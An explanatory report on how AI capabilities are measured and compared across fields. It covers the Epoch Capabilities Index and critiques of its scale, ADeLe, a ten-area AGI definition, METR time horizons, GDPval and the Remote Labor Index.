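This evidence is slight for three reasons. The second component was only just larger than those in random data. Models from the same developer share much of their training, so five Claude models are closer to one independent observation than to five. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which could make patterns look more regular than they are.

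Epoch thinks developers' spending is stronger evidence that improvement in one field doesn't reliably spread to the rest. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated tasks from particular industries for models to practise on, and they would have little reason to do this if improvement did spread reliably. The evidence isn't conclusive, since practice in one industry might also help in others.

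A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual with questions no model has seen. If scores on it still followed the general dimension, that would support the deep explanation, because no developer would have trained for it. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual when training data is secret. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may be a biased sample.

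Haznitrama and colleagues have come fairly close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The models had to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and work out a card-sorting rule that changed without warning. Their average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Developers probably didn't put much work into card sorting, so this result favours the deep explanation.

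The picture version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It correlated strongly (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Reasoning about images may therefore be a partly separate ability. With only ten models, however, an observed correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.97, and an observed correlation of 0.09 with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. The tests are also decades old and widely described, so they are more familiar to models than their unusualness as AI benchmarks suggests.

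A developer could test whether gains in one field carry over to others by taking two copies of the same model, giving one extra training in programming alone, and comparing how well the two do in chemistry and law. Repeating this with different fields would show how much training in each one helps in the others. Outsiders can't learn this from the published scores of released models, because every new release differs from the last in size, data and training method at once.

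If one ability lies behind the scores, models should improve even in fields that nobody has worked on. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, Epoch expects models to keep improving broadly, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying. Fields with few customers or little training data could then fall behind without popular benchmarks showing it. The evidence so far fits a mixture of both explanations, in which much of the improvement in one field spreads to others but focused work still makes a visible difference.

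### Uneven skills

Models can be good at one test and bad at another even when their scores on the two are perfectly correlated. If three models score 90%, 95% and 99% in mathematics, and 10%, 12% and 14% at reading clocks, the rank correlation is 1, but all three read clocks badly. Factor analysis describes the differences between models, so it doesn't reveal a weakness they all share. Models could therefore have only one to three underlying abilities and still have very uneven skills, although the ADeLe Team thinks these two claims are inconsistent.

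Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by R&D World, gives several examples of uneven skill. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On ClockBench, which tests reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Frontier models beat human chemists on average on a set of chemistry questions, but scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which involves reproducing the results of astrophysics papers.

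The clock result is clearer evidence of a weakness than the replication result, because people did the same clock task and found it easy. Replicating an astrophysics paper takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, so a low score may reflect the length of the work more than the subject. PaperArena, another test in the Index, supports this reading. It also tests research work rather than single exam questions, and the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs.

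Haznitrama and colleagues kept the task the same and found a similar weakness with images. In the search for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when the pictures came with text that added no new information. People did about equally well either way. On the abstract patterns, people did better with pictures than with text, while models did worse.

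All of these results are for models from 2025 or early 2026. Scores on other tests have risen quickly since then, so newer models may have narrowed or closed the gaps in clock reading and replication. The results show that a model can reach olympiad standard in mathematics while failing at something most people find easy, but they are poor evidence of which weaknesses remain.

In October 2026, models still had very different strengths. Kimi K3.1 Pro almost matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's test of professional work but scored little more than half as much on HLE-Diamond's exam questions, so the first result would have been a poor predictor of the second.

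## Can one number describe a model's ability across fields?

A single score can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another, but it could stay useful for longer than the benchmarks it is based on. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath's very hard problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly all of WinoGrande's pronoun questions right. Neither test can rank all four models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to rank models that far apart by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

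### One equation for every benchmark

The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve passes through 0.5 at x = 0 and flattens out towards 0 on one side and 1 on the other. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. Solving the equation for the part in brackets gives the log-odds of the score:

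ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

This is the Rasch model from educational testing with two changes. It treats a whole benchmark as one question, and it adds the slope, which sets how fast the score rises with ability. The slope is steep if all the questions in a benchmark are about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all within a narrow range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the slope shallow.

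Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% has log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% has log-odds of −1, so its ability is 1 unit below. The two models differ by 3 units. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. Models A and B score 27% and 88% on the easy test, and models B and C score 27% and 88% on the hard one. B is 3 units above A, and C is 3 units above B, so C is 6 units above A. B is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units more difficult. The equation also predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard test and C would score over 99% on the easy one.

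In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and two scores per test are too few to find them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with at least four scores. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a computer to adjust these values to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on large values. This meant estimating 253 numbers, about one for every five scores.

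The scores cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

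Ratios between scores are meaningless because they change with the choice of scale. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale. On the paper's scale, it scores 46% higher, with 2.65 against 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Are the steps equal?

A scale with an arbitrary zero and unit can still have equal steps, as Celsius does. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He accepts that higher-scoring models are probably better, but argues that the size of each step comes from the assumed curve rather than the data.

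On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% both reflect a gain of about one unit of ability. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the first rise would reflect a gain more than three times as large as the second (23 points against 7).

Ho and colleagues tried such a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the logistic curve for 86.4%. Predictions from either one typically missed by about ten percentage points. The available data therefore give little reason to prefer one curve. Chess ratings, by contrast, moved to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the older formula predicted. Similar evidence for benchmarks would have to come from scores near 0% or 100%, which are too noisy to provide it.

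Lewis concedes that changing the curve would not alter the broad picture much. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so a chart of ranks looks similar even though it omits the size of each step. But ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a company could gain ten ranks instead of one by splitting an upgrade into ten releases.

The larger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers design new tests to separate the best models of the day. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, a wide gap in scores could come from a large difference in ability or from the sharper test. The equation can distinguish these causes only under the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, Lewis argues, the scores determine only the order of the models.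 This is one reason to be careful with claims that progress accelerated in 2024.

Schools face a similar difficulty when they link tests for different ages to follow pupils' progress. Depending on the method, the linked scale can stretch or shrink, so children appear to learn faster or more slowly as they get older. Tests of human ability have much better data than the ECI. They have hundreds of questions that thousands of people may have answered, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, by Lewis's count.

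Researchers could solve part of the problem by finding a set of benchmarks with identical slopes, because one unit of ability would then add the same amount to the log-odds on all of them. But the scale would still measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. Lewis compares such a scale to running speed. Speed has a true zero and equal units, and it helps in football, but a player who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good a footballer.

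I think Lewis is right that the ECI's equal steps are an assumption. Some spacings are still more plausible than others, and he doesn't claim otherwise. People can often tell a large difference from a small one without a precise scale, and an index that made a minor update look larger than the whole change from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would deserve little trust. Such judgements can rule out absurd spacings, but they can't establish that one ten-point gain equals another.

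### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal steps when they extend their analysis to models from before 2023. They estimate GPT-3's ability at 1.01, GPT-4's at 1.62 and GPT-5's at 2.61. (Adding the older models slightly changes the values for the newer ones.) The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 0.99 units, about 1.6 times the 0.61-unit step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The paper describes the later step as possibly twice as large as the earlier one.

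Many people, by contrast, found GPT-5 less of an advance than GPT-4 had been. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between the two may explain this, since people who had used GPT-4o and o3 would already have seen much of the improvement. They also warn that their estimates for early models are unreliable, because they had data on only a handful of models released between 2019 and 2023.

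Lewis's simpler explanation is that the assumed curve produces these step sizes, and that there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Rescaling the three numbers supports this. Taking their logarithms keeps the models in order but makes the two steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. Converting them to time horizons with the formula in Ho and colleagues' paper also keeps the order but makes the second step about 40 times as large as the first.

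People's impressions aren't a reliable measure either, so their disagreement with the index doesn't prove it wrong. But the claim that GPT-5 was the bigger advance compares the sizes of two gains, and the benchmark data can't support that comparison without an extra assumption. The published index begins in 2023, so its charts don't show the comparison with GPT-3.

### What the checks support

Epoch AI already accepts part of Lewis's argument in its guide to the index, which says that an ECI value means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. However, Epoch treats a change in the ECI's growth rate as evidence that progress has become faster or slower. That inference requires each point on the index to represent roughly the same gain in ability.

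The results don't depend heavily on which benchmarks Ho and colleagues include. They repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. Across these repeats, the best models gained a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit also made little difference.

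They also looked for signs that developers had trained their models for particular tests. They split recent benchmarks into those that leading developers had reported results on and those that the developers had not, then estimated models' abilities separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher for the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, so this is weak evidence of such training. The comparison would also miss any training that improved scores on both groups.

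The strongest outside check uses METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had results on both FrontierMath and METR's tasks.

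This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond its own tests. It is weaker evidence that the index's steps are equal because, as Lewis points out, METR also uses a logistic curve to estimate time horizons. Two scales that share an assumption can match even if both misstate the size of a gain.

The index's errors fit the uneven strengths that Epoch had already found in Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. A single number leaves out these differences, which matter to someone choosing a model for programming or for work with images.

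The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each field counts. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. None of the 38 benchmarks is devoted to law or medicine, although MMLU includes questions on both. A model could therefore improve a great deal in law with almost no effect on its ECI.

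Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to match the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with 160 overall. Comparing the two scores can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but it can't establish that a five-point gain in mathematics equals a five-point gain in software engineering.

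### Ten abilities, measured against people

Another approach is to compare models with people rather than with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. Each area is worth 10 points, and a full score of 100 would count as AGI.

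| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues base the score on many small tasks rather than a fixed benchmark. The tasks include recalling a story, keeping a musical beat and working out an unstated rule from feedback, and anyone can test a model on them by hand. The definition therefore depends less on a particular set of questions, but two testers could reach different scores.

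The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. Of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, ten came from processing images and sound. GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information from experience and keep it. The ECI has no obvious way to show such a weakness, because a benchmark usually gives the model everything it needs within a single task.

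*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that when the areas are set in advance, a system can't qualify as AGI just by excelling in a few favourable ones. But high scores in some areas can still hide low scores in others when they are added up. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. It earns 9 points for speed although it can't retain anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent.

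The result also depends on how the areas are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the ten-area total is equivalent to an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero because each has a zero in at least one area. This would prevent high scores in other areas from making up for a missing ability, but it would also hide the large improvement between the two models.

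Human abilities may not be the right categories for machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that concepts such as working memory and processing speed reveal little when applied to AI. The score also can't rise above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves research problems can't score higher in that subject.

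The ten-area score can show which ordinary human abilities a model lacks, but a hospital or law firm can't use it to judge how good the model is at specialist work. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly say it isn't meant to measure professional know-how or directly predict automation.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, the method that defines 18 abilities in advance, starts by rating how much of each ability a question requires. Zhou and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each ability, with levels from 0 to "5 or more" and three example questions at each level. A question about where a woman will look for a marble that someone else moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

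OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on joint ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is close agreement, although the people's ratings could also be wrong.

To measure one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a logistic curve. The ability score is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should succeed more than half the time on level 3 questions that demand little else, and less than half the time on level 5 questions.

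An ability score of this kind is more stable than a percentage when the mix of questions changes. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If testers added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its percentage would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3.

Testing another model wouldn't change Llama's score either, but ECI values can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results, even for models whose own results haven't changed. The ADeLe Team considers this dependence on other models a serious weakness.

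Because ADeLe scores questions and models on the same scales, it can also explain individual failures. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. The ECI predicts only an average score for a whole benchmark, so it can't distinguish the benchmark's easy questions from its hard ones.

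To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model, using the questions' ratings and the model's past results. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly, the program identified which was which 88% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 85% of the time on unfamiliar kinds. It matters that the drop was small, because users' questions may be quite unlike those in the benchmarks.

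The profiles also suggest why models improve. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and, less predictably, understanding people. A single index would show both kinds of improvement simply as a higher score.

ADeLe avoids some of the ECI's problems, but its levels may not be equally spaced. The spacing depends on how people wrote the scoring guides, so moving from level 3 to level 4 may be a larger achievement for one ability than for another. The first version covers only text, and it puts knowledge of medicine, law, education and business on a single "applied sciences" scale. If a model improved in medicine but not in law, its score on that scale would rise, but readers couldn't tell from the score which field had improved.

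The ADeLe Team has asked for help with a new version because AI has advanced so quickly since the first appeared in March 2025. If a model succeeds on most level 5 questions, testers need harder ones to measure its ability accurately.

### Four abilities instead of one

A four-axis version of the ECI, published in 2026, keeps the logistic curve but gives each model four abilities:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)

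Here g is the score from random guessing, C₁ to C₄ are the model's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are their weights for the benchmark, and d sets the benchmark's difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the equation adds them together. The researchers also tried an equation that required every ability at once, but couldn't find a stable solution.

The comparison included groups of people as well as models, from average members of the public to committees of experts. People and models are hard to place on one scale because their strengths differ. Most people do very well on abstract picture puzzles but score near chance on specialist science questions, and many models do the reverse, so a single ability score can't rank them correctly on both.

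The researchers named each of the four abilities for the benchmarks that depended on it most. One covers abstract puzzles, another scientific knowledge and reasoning, a third long tasks such as repairing software, and the last older question-answering tests. By late summer 2026, the best models appeared to outperform every human group on the science ability but trail experts on abstract puzzles. On long tasks, they were close to skilled people without specialist training.

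The lead in science partly reflects how much a model can recall across many subjects, which isn't the same as being able to do research. The apparent human lead on the older tests means very little, because nobody had run the leading models on the benchmarks that most clearly define that ability.

Estimating four abilities also takes more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores were available. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. To get a consistent set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new releases usually improve on earlier ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed average people on abstract puzzles according to those six runs, but not according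 to the other four.

The extra abilities still seem worthwhile, because the four-ability version predicted held-back scores much better than a one-ability version. It can indicate the broad kinds of task on which models do better or worse than people. But the objection about unequal steps applies to each of the four scales, and where the human groups fall on them depends partly on assumptions the researchers added.

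### Choosing a measure for the question

None of these designs replaces the others, because each one suits a different question.

| Design | Question it can help answer | Question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Which of two models does better across many benchmarks, even if they took different ones? | Is one gain twice as large as another? |
| Ten-area score | Which abilities of an educated adult does a model lack? | How good is it at specialist work? |
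| ADeLe | Is a model likely to succeed on a particular task, and why? | Is one level of progress equally large for every ability? |
| Four-axis index | On which broad kinds of task do models lead or trail people? | Exactly how large is the lead? |

None of these four measures can show whether a new model improved more in law or in mathematics. The ECI combines the two fields in one score. The ten-area score covers mathematics but not professional law, and the four-axis index has no separate ability for either. ADeLe has a scale for knowledge of mathematics and related subjects, but its scale for law also includes medicine and business. Even with a separate scale for each field, comparing gains would require showing why a step on one equals a step on the other. One way is to use a unit that has a meaning outside the tests, such as the hours a skilled person would need to do the work.

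## Can human working time or expert grading compare fields?

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people. Work in both law and programming can be timed in hours, so different fields could share that unit.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

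Next, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which is about average for METR's tasks. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance is 23%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes.

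One of the method's main designers points out in a January 2026 note for METR that some work isn't worth giving to a model unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the same curve, the 98% horizon would be only 40 seconds. But METR doesn't have enough tasks to check the curve at such high success rates.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

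### Other benchmarks, measured in minutes

METR's own tasks are mostly about software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software to see whether other fields looked similar. Few of the benchmarks came with good human timings, so METR had to improvise.

| Test | Source of the human times |
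|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH (competition problems) | One METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | The same researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| Mock AIME (a harder mathematics contest) | How a contestant might divide three hours among 15 questions |
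| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |
| Tesla self-driving | Driving time implied by the distance between driver interventions |

Many of these benchmarks also have only an overall published score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the score. On METR's own tasks, this estimate was usually within 25% of the one from the full method. It can be far off when the real slope is different. A model that gets 90% on 20-minute tasks has a horizon of about four hours if the slope is 0.6, but only about 70 minutes if the slope is 1.2.

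The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, contest mathematics and most kinds of programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Contest mathematics had one of the fastest rates, doubling about every three months on Mock AIME. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled in about 20 months, although METR notes that its competitor Waymo is probably far ahead.

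The models' clearest weakness was operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning tests, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes when the software horizon was 100 minutes. Inaccurate clicks partly explain this, since they appeared in more than 75% of a sample of OSWorld failures. They are a less convincing explanation for the short horizons on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks where models could read the page's underlying structure. These results are old, and OSWorld scores had risen a great deal by the end of 2025, so the computer-use horizon has grown since.

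### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is plausible when a longer task has more steps, each of which can go wrong. METR left out benchmarks where the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. With a slope of 0.25 and a one-hour horizon, a model would succeed on 62% of 15-minute tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks, so task length would be a weak predictor of success.

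Video length is the wrong measure for estimating a model's time horizon on Video-MME. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip, and a person can skip to the relevant part. On another video benchmark, METR counted only the relevant parts, and length still had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's success.

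On GPQA Diamond, questions that take people longer seemed to be harder for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose few mistakes may come more from faulty questions than from long ones. Price also didn't work as a substitute for time on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and METR doesn't know why.

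### METR's own limits

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They come with complete instructions, they need no knowledge of a particular company, and software can usually score the result. METR's two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

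The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It had just expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. That change, together with new testing software and random variation, lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. It now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

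Human times also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Timing people who take twice as long would double a field's horizon without any change in the model, so a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and one of 50 minutes in programming could reflect the same ability. The mathematics times in the July 2025 comparison depend largely on one researcher's speed and judgement.

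Doubling times compare fields more reliably than horizon lengths do. If the people timed in one field are always twice as slow as those in another, every horizon in that field is twice as long, but the doubling time is unchanged. METR's finding that models improved faster at contest mathematics than at self-driving is therefore safer than any claim about which of two fields had the longer horizon.

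### Are exponential horizons really steady progress?

A horizon that doubles every few months sounds like explosive growth in ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suggests that much of the explosion may come from the way people work. As a task gets harder for a person, the time it takes tends to grow exponentially:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

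If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a human needs by the same amount, a model that improves at a steady rate will have a horizon that grows exponentially. Its ability would be proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, and a straight line on METR's logarithmic charts would represent steady progress.

Research on human test-takers gives this some support. Their completion times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. In a common statistical model of those times, a difference in ability multiplies the time instead of adding to it. Lewis gives the example of a mathematics doctoral student who might answer an exam question in a tiny fraction of the time an educated adult would need, since the adult would have to learn the material first. Few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics.

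Taking the minutes literally also produces strange comparisons between models. By the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. In minutes, that single update added 426, more than all the progress in the history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

There is also a reasonable case for the literal reading. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. People might also perceive large differences in ability as smaller than they are, as they do with loud sounds. Lewis accepts that the data fit either reading and that the choice between them is partly a matter of taste.

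The gap in computer use looks smaller on a logarithmic scale. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind. If horizons double every four months, that is about two years of progress, which is also METR's estimate of the delay.

But a doubling of human time may not add the same amount of difficulty in every field. Success fell much more steeply with each doubling on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that hard contest problems are difficult for reasons besides length. For the two slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than the five times METR had assumed. Counting doublings therefore has the same weakness as counting points on the ECI.

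### Asking professionals to compare the work

Expert grading does not depend on task length predicting difficulty. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked professionals to compare a model's finished work with a person's in the same occupation. They chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, favouring those with the highest total wages and work done mostly on a computer.

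People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a finished product made by a professional, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Professionals took about seven hours per task on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the human and model versions without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison.

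Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where graders judged its work to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. It was especially good at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Models did worse on longer tasks, and GPT-5 also did worse when the prompt left out helpful context, such as where to find a figure in the files.

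The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The graders also disagreed fairly often, with two human experts giving the same verdict 71% of the time. When a new group reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. In about 3%, they judged its work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a loss over a minor flaw.

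The time saved was much smaller than the win rate might suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, checks the result, and redoes the task if the model's version isn't better than a person's:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × human time

On these tasks, people took 404 minutes on average and needed 109 minutes to check a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate w of 39%, not counting ties. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times faster than a person, but using it this way would make the professional only 1.12 times faster overall.

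GDPval comes closer than a time horizon to comparing fields such as law and nursing, because professionals in each field set the standard. In the first results, the best models were already near parity with people working in government, retail and wholesale, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. But the 220 graded tasks include only five for each occupation, so a different verdict on one task would move an occupation's score by 20 points. Differences between sectors are therefore more reliable than differences between occupations.

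Scores rose quickly after that. In February 2026 the top score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole freelance projects, and they have scored far lower on it. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They include animations, architectural plans, product designs, music and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

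Three evaluators compare each AI version with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most of them think the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In the first round, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators judged 45.6% of all the AI work poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete. In one typical failure, the AI produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

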